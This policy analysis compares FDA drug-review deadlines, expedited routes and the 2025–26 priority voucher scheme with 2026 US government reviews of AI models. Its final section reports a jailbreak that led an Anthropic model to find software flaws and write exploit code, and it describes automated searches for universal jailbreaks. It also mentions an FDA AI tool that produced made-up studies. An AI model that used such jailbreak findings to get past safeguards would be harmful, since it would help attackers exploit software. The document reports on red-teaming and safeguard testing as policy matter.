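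Carpenter accepted that the study contained mistakes but said that the FDA's own records also had errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. After he corrected the data and added more recent cases, the rate was 15% for 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% for 226 others, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*. The gap narrowed but remained large. The rates represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so moving a few drugs from one group to the other would noticeably change the result.

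The 2011 study covered more drugs and years and provides very strong evidence on timing. Carpenter and colleagues estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a still-unapproved drug in each month of its review. For priority drugs after 1992, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month under the original goal and moved to the tenth after Congress shortened the goal, although the drop after the tenth month was not statistically significant.

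The safety results came from 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for near-deadline drugs as for others, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Near-deadline drugs also had more safety alerts. The analysis controlled for the disease, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience with the FDA. The result also held when near-deadline drugs were matched with similar drugs approved at other times.

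Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the FDA rushed the last stage of the review, when it settles the wording of the label and may consult outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that they had too little time at this stage. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed before 1992.

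In another study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of almost 12 years. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reported that 32% had a later safety event and that the rate was significantly higher for drugs approved near the deadline. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer safety events, according to Pharmacy Times, so a short review is not necessarily careless.

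A possible reason is that the FDA approves straightforward drugs early and takes until the deadline to decide on doubtful ones. The doubtful drugs would then have more problems later even if the deadline had never caused a mistake. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out with their controls, but a reviewer's private doubts don't appear in a dataset. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that most of the easily measured facts about a review did not predict later problems, except for priority status and a boxed warning at approval. They concluded that reviewers might not be able to foresee these problems from the data they have. One of them, Clark Nardinelli, had publicly disputed the 2008 study, so they were not neutral, but their point is reasonable.

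### Surges in December and at month-ends

Cohen, Gurun and Li looked for signs that regulators rush approvals even without a formal deadline. They collected 3,312 American approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014. December accounted for 15% of the American approvals and 21% of the others, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. In the United States, the last ten days of a month had 45% more approvals than the other ten-day periods. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not in the Asian countries, and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in the United States.

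The researchers think this pattern arises because officials like to finish pending work before a natural break. Neither the formal goals nor the FDA's financial year, which ends in September, would produce it. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects in both the United States and the European Union, after controls for disease and year, though the American estimate is significant only at the 10% level. For drugs approved at the end of a month, the increase was about as large in the United States but only about 8% in Europe.

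Cohen and colleagues tested two other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, which makes it less likely that agencies save their hardest cases for the end of the year. Companies also didn't appear to time risky applications for a December decision. American drugs that should have come due in December, based on their filing dates, had no more reported harm than the rest.

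They also estimated the number of deaths. The United States and the European Union approve about 77 drugs each December, and a comparable drug approved in another month has about 1,200 adverse reports. A 20% excess comes to roughly 18,500 extra reports. In the American data 7.6% of reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raise the figure to as many as 9,000. The estimate is rough because a report records only a suspicion that the drug caused the harm, and popular drugs get more reports, although the researchers controlled for popularity in the American data. They had no measure of how much patients gained from the same drugs, so they could not say whether the rush did more harm than good.

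The FDA replied that almost 40% of its approvals came in December from the 1980s until 1992 and that it has spread them more evenly since, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*. If that figure covers the same drugs as the study, much of the American surge dates from before the user-fee goals. A regulator without a formal clock may therefore still rush at the end of the year instead of at the end of each review. Cohen and colleagues suggested capping approvals in any month, or giving drugs approved in a busy period a second look before they go on sale.

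### Gains from faster access

Patients also suffer when a good drug arrives late. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access under PDUFA saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They also estimated the harm from drugs that were submitted under the first two rounds of PDUFA and later left the market for safety reasons. Their extreme upper bound for that loss was 56,000 life-years, so the gain is at least three times the loss on these figures. A later summary by Philipson and Sun put the benefit of faster reviews to companies and patients at $18 billion to $31 billion, and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

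The economists used sales data and the dates of approvals and withdrawals. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a digest of the study, lists several cautions about their assumptions. The upper bound is the most doubtful part, because doctors report only a fraction of the harm drugs do. One very popular drug with an unrecognised risk, such as Vioxx, could change the balance. Merck withdrew the painkiller in 2004, after millions of people had taken it, because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

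PDUFA set deadlines for the FDA and also gave it money for more reviewers. Some of the gain that Philipson and colleagues measured may have come from the extra staff, and a deadline without the money might have produced more harm and less benefit. A government that wanted an FDA-style clock for another industry would need to fund reviewers as well as set deadlines.

### What the findings support together

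The findings of harm and benefit are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Philipson and colleagues compared faster reviews with the slower ones before 1992, while Carpenter and colleagues mainly compared drugs within the faster system. Patients can be better off overall with a ten-month clock even if the drugs approved in its last two months are riskier than the rest.

Deadlines clearly change when the FDA decides. The peak in approvals moved when Congress moved the deadline, which would be hard to explain otherwise. Deadlines probably also make some approvals less safe, though this is less certain. The association between deadlines and less safe approvals held after the data were corrected and the sample was extended, and Downing and colleagues found it too. None of these studies could show how the same drug would have fared with a longer review, so the size of the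 effect remains unclear, and the estimates of deaths deserve little weight.

If the main danger comes from difficult cases still unresolved at the deadline, lengthening every review would be wasteful, because it would delay the easy drugs too and the reviews might simply expand to fill the new limit. A regulator could instead keep the short clock and make it easier to stop for the few cases that need longer. The FDA now extends reviews mostly when the company sends in new material, and a refusal can delay the company by a year. The proposed goals for 2028 to 2032 include a one-time extension at the FDA's discretion, according to Arnold & Porter, which would give reviewers another option when they have not finished by the deadline.

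## The FDA's faster routes and emergency authorisation

In December 2020 the FDA authorised two Covid-19 vaccines, each within three weeks of the company's request. In 2025 it began promising decisions on selected drugs in one to two months. Both routes cut a review of six months or more to a few weeks. But the FDA had been preparing for the vaccine reviews since the spring of 2020, while in the later scheme it set the deadline first and then chose drugs to fit it.

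### What each route shortens

The FDA already had more than half a dozen programmes for speeding up reviews, all approved by Congress, according to the Associated Press report *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026). A drug can use several at once. The FDA's drug centre approved 50 novel drugs in 2024, 33 of which used at least one of the four routes with a figure in the last column.

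| Route | What it shortens | Main criteria | Novel drugs approved in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority review | The review clock | Would significantly improve treatment of a serious condition | 28 of 50 |
| Rolling review | The wait before reading starts | Usually fast track or breakthrough status | – |
| Real-time oncology review | The wait before reading starts | Cancer drug with clear trial results | – |
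| Fast track | Trial planning, through more advice | Serious condition, and data suggesting the drug could meet an unmet need | 22 of 50 |
| Breakthrough status | Trial planning, through intensive advice from senior staff | Serious condition, and early evidence in patients of a substantial improvement | 18 of 50 |
| Accelerated approval | The evidence needed before sale | Serious condition, and an effect on a measure likely to predict benefit | 7 of 50 |
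| Emergency use authorisation | The evidence and the review | Declared emergency with no adequate approved alternative | – |

Priority review shortens the FDA's review goal from ten months to six without changing the evidence required. A company can also earn a voucher for priority review by developing a drug for certain tropical or rare childhood diseases, then use it on another drug or sell it. According to the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group (CSPI, 2026), FDA officials told the GAO in 2016 that the childhood-disease vouchers interfered with the FDA's ability to set priorities by public health need.

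Under rolling review, a company sends the FDA finished sections of its application while it is still writing the rest. The official review time starts only when the last section arrives, so it leaves out some of the time staff spend reading. Real-time oncology review, which the FDA began in 2018, applies the same idea to cancer drugs by letting staff see the main trial results before they get the full application.

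Fast track and breakthrough status help mostly during the trials. The company meets FDA staff more often and can agree with them early on what would make a trial convincing, which may keep it from running a poorly designed one. A drug can qualify for fast track on laboratory or animal data, but breakthrough status requires evidence from patients.

Accelerated approval carries the most risk of these four established routes. The FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, and the company must confirm the real benefit after the drug is on sale. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, was approved this way in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until April 2023. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, and about a third of those trials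 were past their planned completion dates. Congress then allowed the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

CSPI cites a study in which drugs approved through expedited routes had a 38% higher rate of later safety changes to their labels than other drugs. Even perfect reviewing would probably leave some difference, because these drugs often reach the market after smaller or shorter trials.

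### The Covid-19 vaccines

An emergency use authorisation temporarily permits the use of a product without approving it. Once the health secretary has declared that an emergency justifies it, the FDA may authorise a product that "may be effective" if its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. The law sets no deadline for the review. This standard is low enough that a product can be authorised on weak evidence. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for patients in hospital with Covid-19, and it revoked the authorisation in June.

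The FDA set a much higher standard for vaccines, which millions of healthy people would take, and published it in advance. In June 2020 it told developers that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective in a placebo-controlled trial. In October it added that trials should follow the median participant for at least two months after the last dose, because most serious reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks. The White House held up the October document, and President Trump called the rules a "political hit job" because they made authorisation before the November election almost impossible.

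| | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Large trial began | 27 Jul 2020 | 27 Jul 2020 |
| Participants | about 44,000 | about 30,400 |
| Covid-19 cases, vaccine group and placebo group | 8 and 162 | 11 and 185 |
| Company requested authorisation | 20 Nov 2020 | 30 Nov 2020 |
| Advisory committee vote | 10 Dec: 17 for, 4 against, 1 abstention | 17 Dec: 20 for, 0 against, 1 abstention |
| FDA authorised the vaccine | 11 Dec 2020 | 18 Dec 2020 |
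| Request to authorisation | 21 days | 18 days |

The authorisation date depended more on the follow-up rule than on the review. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine was more than 90% effective, then waited 11 days to file so that its safety data would reach two months. It filed 116 days after the trial began, over five times as long as the review took.

Both vaccines had fast track status by July. Before the request arrived, FDA staff had already commented on the trial plans, seen early human results and received information on manufacturing. They therefore knew what kind of final data to expect and which questions they would need to answer. An AI regulator could prepare in the same way by agreeing on tests with a developer before the model finishes training.

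The FDA set the date of the advisory meeting on the day Pfizer filed. Staff had 18 days for their analysis, which they published two days before the committee met. The companies supplied data on individual participants as well as summaries, and FDA statisticians reran the main analyses. Pfizer's trial had 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, so no reasonable reanalysis would have reversed the result, and reviewers could spend more of their time on safety and manufacturing.

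The committee of outside experts met in public for most of a day on each vaccine. Some members who voted against Pfizer's vaccine objected to including 16- and 17-year-olds, for whom there was little data. Two days before the Pfizer meeting, on the first day of Britain's vaccination campaign, two health workers had severe allergic reactions. The FDA's instructions for the vaccine warned against giving it to anyone with a history of severe allergy to its ingredients.

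The government did put pressure on the agency. Britain had authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, and newspapers reported that on 11 December the White House chief of staff told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise it that day or resign. Hahn disputed that account. The FDA had already announced that morning that it was moving towards authorisation, so the pressure probably affected the timing more than the decision.

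A longer review would not have found the rarest harms. If none of *n* people in a trial suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. About 21,700 people received Pfizer's vaccine in the trial, so it could easily have missed a harm affecting fewer than one person in 7,000. Inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men after the second dose, emerged in 2021 after millions of doses, and the FDA added a warning that June.

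The speed also strained staff and disrupted other work, so the FDA couldn't handle every application this way. Reviewers worked nights, weekends and Thanksgiving. Some companies developing gene therapies, which the same FDA centre reviews, complained that it was answering their meeting requests in writing instead of meeting them. When Pfizer applied for full approval in 2021, the FDA brought in staff from elsewhere in the agency and put off other work. It approved the vaccine 97 days after receiving the complete application, by which time it had data on about 12,000 vaccinated people followed for at least six months.

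The authorisations also weakened later evidence, because the companies then offered the vaccine to volunteers who had received the placebo. This was fair to the volunteers, but it ended most of the comparison that could have measured longer-term effects.

### How the National Priority Voucher works

Then-FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher in June 2025. Each voucher belongs to one drug, and the company can't sell it. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, a product must serve at least one of five priorities: responding to a public health crisis, offering an innovative treatment, meeting a large unmet medical need, bringing manufacturing to the United States, or making treatment more affordable. The FDA had traditionally avoided considering price, as former chief counsel Dan Troy pointed out in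 Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026).

A company applies for a voucher with a 350-word statement of interest, or FDA staff nominate a drug. One official, usually the deputy chief medical officer, makes the choice. Under the FDA's internal procedure, *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026), that official should consult reviewers and record the reasons, but need not rank candidates. The FDA adopted the first version of this procedure in December 2025, after it had begun awarding vouchers. Senior officials also offered vouchers to companies that had not asked for them. Perrone reported that reviewers learned from GlaxoSmithKline that one such official had contacted the company.

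CSPI found no published reason for 13 of the 22 voucher awards. Ten of the 22 drugs belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. In April 2026 Trump ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and six days later it announced three, two for psilocybin and one for methylone. Makary valued a voucher at more than $100 million, so favouritism in awarding them would matter a great deal to competitors.

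The FDA staff presentation *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026) sets out the timetable. The company sends manufacturing data and a draft label 60 days before the full application. The completeness check takes 14 to 21 days instead of 60, and the review takes 30 to 60 days. The whole sequence takes 104 to 141 days, or longer if the FDA has to inspect factories abroad. Even without counting trials, the fastest drug route takes longer than the average gap between main releases at OpenAI and Anthropic.

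Accounts differ on who decides whether to approve the drug. In January 2026 Perrone's sources described a vote by senior FDA leaders in which staff reviewers took no part. According to the February presentation, the review team presents its findings to a council, which holds a non-binding vote on whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The council may include experts nominated by the reviewers. A director from the review team is supposed to sign the final decision, although more senior managers can overrule it. The FDA may have changed the procedure after criticism, or its practice may have been looser than the written rules.

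### Voucher reviews in practice

| Product and use | Voucher announced | Outcome | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentin XR, antibiotic | 16 Oct 2025 | Approved 9 Dec 2025 | 54 |
| Bitopertin, porphyria | 16 Oct 2025 | Refusal announced 13 Feb 2026 | 120 |
| Hernexeos, lung cancer | 6 Nov 2025 | Approved 26 Feb 2026 | 112 |
| Tecvayli combination, multiple myeloma | 15 Dec 2025 | Approved 5 Mar 2026 | 80 |
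| Wegovy, higher dose, obesity | 6 Nov 2025 | Approved 19 Mar 2026 | 133 |
| Foundayo, obesity | 6 Nov 2025 | Approved 1 Apr 2026 | 146 |
| Otarmeni, genetic hearing loss | 16 Oct 2025 | Approved 23 Apr 2026 | 189 |
| Bizengri, bile duct cancer | 5 May 2026 | Approved 8 May 2026 | 3 |
| Casgevy, sickle cell disease in young children | 6 Nov 2025 | Approved 1 Jul 2026 | 237 |
| Lipfendra, high cholesterol | 19 Dec 2025 | Approved 17 Jul 2026 | 210 |
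| Rasonque, pancreatic cancer | 16 Oct 2025 | Approved 26 Aug 2026 | 314 |
| Jemperli, rectal cancer | 6 Nov 2025 | Approved 19 Oct 2026 | 347 |

The dates come from CSPI and the FDA's list, which had 11 approvals in October 2026. The median time from voucher to approval for those 11 was 146 days. This is not the length of the review, because a company can receive a voucher up to two years before it files. That may have happened with some of the slower drugs, whereas the FDA must have almost finished reviewing Bizengri when it awarded the voucher.

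Where the start of a review is known, the FDA missed its target. Lilly said the review of Foundayo, its weight-loss pill, began in early November 2025, according to Reuters' *Some drugmakers quietly concerned about legal risk with speedy FDA review program*, so approval took nearly five months. How much time the voucher saved depends on the comparison. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) lists Foundayo among the drugs approved about eight months sooner or more. But the FDA already had a deadline of 20 May for the pill, according to BioSpace's *FDA delays decision for Lilly's obesity pill orforglipron, other priority voucher awardees*, and approved it only seven weeks before then. Some of the other applications were for new uses of existing drugs and would probably not have taken ten months anyway.

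Internal documents seen by Reuters in January 2026 showed that the FDA had postponed at least four decisions. The most serious case was Tzield, a Sanofi diabetes drug already on sale, which the company wanted to offer to more patients. Reviewers had planned to decide on 21 November 2025. After a death they considered related to treatment, and reports of a seizure and a blood clot, they delayed the decision by more than a month. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called it "a very good sign" that the FDA was willing to hold a drug back. In May 2026, according to press reports cited by CSPI, Sanofi asked to leave the programme because a political appointee had become involved in the review.

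The clearest test was bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a rare disorder that makes sunlight painful. Disc's surrogate endpoint was a fall in the level of a toxic substance in the blood, and its main trial had 75 patients. The FDA accepted that the high dose lowered the substance by about 40%, but refused approval because it found no evidence that this helped patients tolerate the sun, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher*. Disc was already running a trial of about 150 patients that measured time in the sun directly.

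That refusal also hurt other applicants. According to press reports cited by CSPI, the dermatology reviewers had to work only on bitopertin and still asked for more time.

### Objections and the FDA's reply

Perrone reported that two senior officials declined to approve drugs under the programme. George Tidmarsh, the head of the drug centre, doubted its legality, and Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, turned the role down after looking into the legal implications. The deputy chief medical officer, whose post was responsible for choosing the drugs, then also signed the approvals for a time.

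Staff had practical objections. Lilly asked for a one-week completeness check on its pill and settled for two weeks. One person involved in the review told Perrone anonymously that chemistry data seemed to be missing, and that a senior official had said reviewers could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The department would not discuss the account. A completeness check is meant to prevent the problem this person described, because reviewers who start with an incomplete file have to chase the missing data as the review deadline approaches.

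Congress never authorised the scheme, which leaves it open to legal challenge. *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026), by former FDA official Grail Sipes, describes several possible challenges. A company could sue because a rival got a voucher and it did not. A patient harmed by a voucher drug could argue that the FDA had reviewed the risk too hastily for the label to protect the manufacturer. Courts have also become less willing to defer to agencies on what a statute means. Some drug companies stayed away for these reasons, according to Reuters. But Troy, who had questioned the use of price, thought the law gives the commissioner wide discretion over how to organise reviews.

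Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine, argued that the FDA could not do the same detailed review in one to two months and lacked the staff to try. The deadline studies partly support this worry, because drugs approved close to the FDA's much longer deadlines had more safety problems later.

The FDA replies that only the speed has changed. It maintained in its *FAQs* that its ordinary review teams evaluate the applications and that the council only makes recommendations. Its fact sheet describes the timetable as flexible targets that reviewers can ask to extend. The delays and the refusal of bitopertin support that claim, but they also mean that the promise of one to two months never reliably described the programme.

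By late 2026 the scheme had stalled. The FDA awarded no vouchers after Makary left in May. On 12 November Reuters reported, citing sources, that the agency had shelved the programme. One source said that applications remained open but did not advance. The health department said the pilot was continuing. According to McGovern's summary of the Reuters report, the 22 vouchers had led to 12 approvals, and nine drugs were still in the programme, with career scientists now controlling their timetables. Two of the later approvals, Lipfendra and Rasonque, never went before the council.

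The FDA still had no permanent head. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, on 18 November, and analysts expected a Congress controlled by Democrats to decide on the next nominee (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). Leading Democrats on health policy had said the vouchers invited corruption, so the scheme is unlikely to return in the same form.

### AI tools for reviewers

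The FDA has promoted AI as another way to save time. In May 2025 it publicised a reviewer's remark that AI did in minutes a task that used to take three days. In June it gave staff Elsa, a tool based on a large language model, to summarise reports of side effects, compare labels and help with reading trial protocols. In July CNN reported that some employees had found made-up studies in Elsa's output, so they had to check everything it produced.

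For voucher drugs, the FDA is exploring AI agents for narrower jobs, such as checking an application against the filing checklist, while a human reviewer oversees the result. This is a sensible place to start because a reviewer can easily confirm that a document is missing. The FDA has not published figures that separate the time saved by AI from the time saved by early submissions and shorter checks. As at the NRC, most of the speed so far seems to come from organisation and staffing. Better AI could considerably shorten the time spent reading applications, but the Covid-19 vaccines would still have needed two months of follow-up.

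### The four questions for vaccines and vouchers

Both routes could end in refusal or changes. The FDA kept AstraZeneca's American vaccine trial on hold for more than six weeks in autumn 2020 after a participant fell ill, although the British trial had resumed within days. In 2022 it declined to authorise Covaxin, an Indian vaccine, for children. The voucher programme has led to 12 approvals and one refusal, as well as the four delays.

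The vaccine reviewers were better placed to judge the evidence than the voucher reviewers are. They had helped to shape the trials, they reanalysed the participants' data, and outside experts then questioned their conclusions in public. Voucher reviewers also look beyond the company's summary, and they found the safety reports on Tzield. But the council meets in private, a week or two before the target date, and may receive its papers only days before it meets. If the account of missing chemistry data is right, the reviewers of Lilly's drug started without a complete file.

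The vaccine reviewers were under political pressure to finish, with no formal deadline they could pause. Voucher reviewers can get an extension, but they must ask the official who selects the drugs. That official has an interest in the programme's success, so someone else should grant extensions.

The two cases differ most clearly in staffing. In 2020 the FDA concentrated its vaccine experts on a few similar products and let other work wait. The voucher programme spread 22 very different products across several divisions after the drug centre had lost about a fifth of its staff in a year. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026.

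The FDA properly scrutinised the vaccines, as it did bitopertin and Tzield under the voucher programme. The other voucher approvals are harder to judge, and Lilly's pill is the most doubtful of those that staff have described. The programme probably did less damage than its critics feared because reviewers kept missing its deadlines. If the FDA had enforced the deadline of one to two months, it would have had to decide on Tzield before investigating the death.

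## United States government reviews of AI models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two AI models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a third, because officials feared that all three could help hackers. The public regained access to Anthropic's model after 19 days and got OpenAI's after 13. These reviews were far shorter than any for a reactor or a new drug, but they had no published deadline, test or grounds for refusal. The White House finished written rules for later reviews in August but was still refusing to release them at the end of October.

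### From Mythos Preview to the June order

The episodes began in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld it from general release and gave selected organisations access under Project Glasswing, a cyberdefence programme.

White House officials then disagreed over whether the government should check such models itself. In May a senior economic adviser confirmed that officials were discussing a required review before release, and compared it to the FDA's testing of drugs. The next day other aides played the idea down. One of them called the supporters of regulation a minority, according to *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026). Infighting over how restrictive the programme should be delayed the executive order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration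 asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A draft in May included a request for up to 90 days of access before release, while the industry wanted 14. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June with a limit of 30 days.

The order covers only the danger from a model's hacking ability. Under the Federal Register text, agencies must develop classified tests of that ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, decides this after consulting other officials. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't be covered unless it was also very capable at hacking.

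A developer may ask whether a model will qualify for review while still building it. The 30 days of government access end when the model has its first restricted release, to "trusted partners" whom the developer and officials choose together. Some news reports, including *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026), describe the period as 30 days before public release, which would be a shorter wait. A developer that gave officials the full 30 days and then ran a two-week preview would release the model to the public after about six weeks.

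The order provides no new money and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. It also sets out no procedure for officials to follow if a model they test worries them. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed three ways the scheme could miss a risk: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short.

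### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. As with the later 5.2 pair, Fable was the public version, and Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a few Glasswing partners. In the weeks before the launch, US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

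At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. Export controls normally require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. This directive required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Commerce threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, the Miami Herald reported, but gave Anthropic no details of its security concern.

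The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this was routine defensive work. It tested at least eight other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, from its smallest line.

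The administration objected partly to Anthropic's conduct, saying the company had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, as cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the finding.

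On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which Bove put at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. Lutnick kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, presumably because officials could control who used it.

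On 30 June Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos 5 access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, so it seems to have treated official agreement as necessary even without a licence requirement.

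News reports put the length of the shutdown at two weeks (Bove's headline), 18 days (Cybersecurity News) and about three weeks (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The controls lasted 18 days, and the public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days.

Anthropic's one known technical fix was an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

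If the old safeguards were that good, the shutdown is hard to justify in hindsight. It was easier to justify on 12 June, when officials had a report of a jailbreak but couldn't yet know how narrow the weakness was. Without safeguards, the model was better than any other at exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic. Stopping sales before testing was defensible, though it would have been fairer to tell the company what the evidence was.

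Government testers had examined Fable 5 before its release, but this did not protect Anthropic because they had made no formal decision that another department would have had to respect. A company with a reactor permit or a drug approval at least has a document that the government must formally suspend or revoke, whereas Anthropic had only its test results. Companies that dislike needing government permission may underrate this drawback of a review that ends without a decision.

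There was also no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same thing. A government could use a scale like this to decide when to intervene, if the companies weren't the only ones doing the scoring.

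The directive's legal basis was also questionable. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown identified two sources of authority in the directive. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia.

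Neither had been used in this way before. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), as controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software over the internet was not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown accepted that the reported hacking abilities gave the government's fear some factual basis, but found no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person in the world. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Lutnick lifted the directive within 18 days, so the court may have little left to decide.

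### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic switched off its models, according to a source quoted by Axios. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, then asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of partners. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. The source said the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because he wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

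OpenAI agreed, though it had planned an open launch. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, it began a limited preview with partners whose names it had shared with the government. How these partners were chosen was unclear even to OpenAI, whose executives could not share details of how the White House approved customers, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this a habit, arguing that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It presented the preview as a short-term step until there was a repeatable procedure.

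To test the model, OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip. It also hired outside experts to attack the safeguards by hand. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. CAISI ran the government's tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

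On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale two days later. The White House objected to that description. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies." But OpenAI itself had described receiving a green light from government leaders, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*. Quartz (2026) also reported that the launch followed the administration's approval.

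| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 9 June, to the public | 9 June, to selected partners | 26 June, to selected partners |
| Government action | Export-control directive, 12 June | Export-control directive, 12 June | Request to limit the launch |
| Partial access allowed | None | 26 June, approved US organisations | From the start |
| Restrictions ended | 30 June | 30 June | 7 July, by press accounts |
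| Available to the public | 1 July | Not intended for the public | 9 July |
| Delay | 19 days | 14 days for the first organisations | 13 days |

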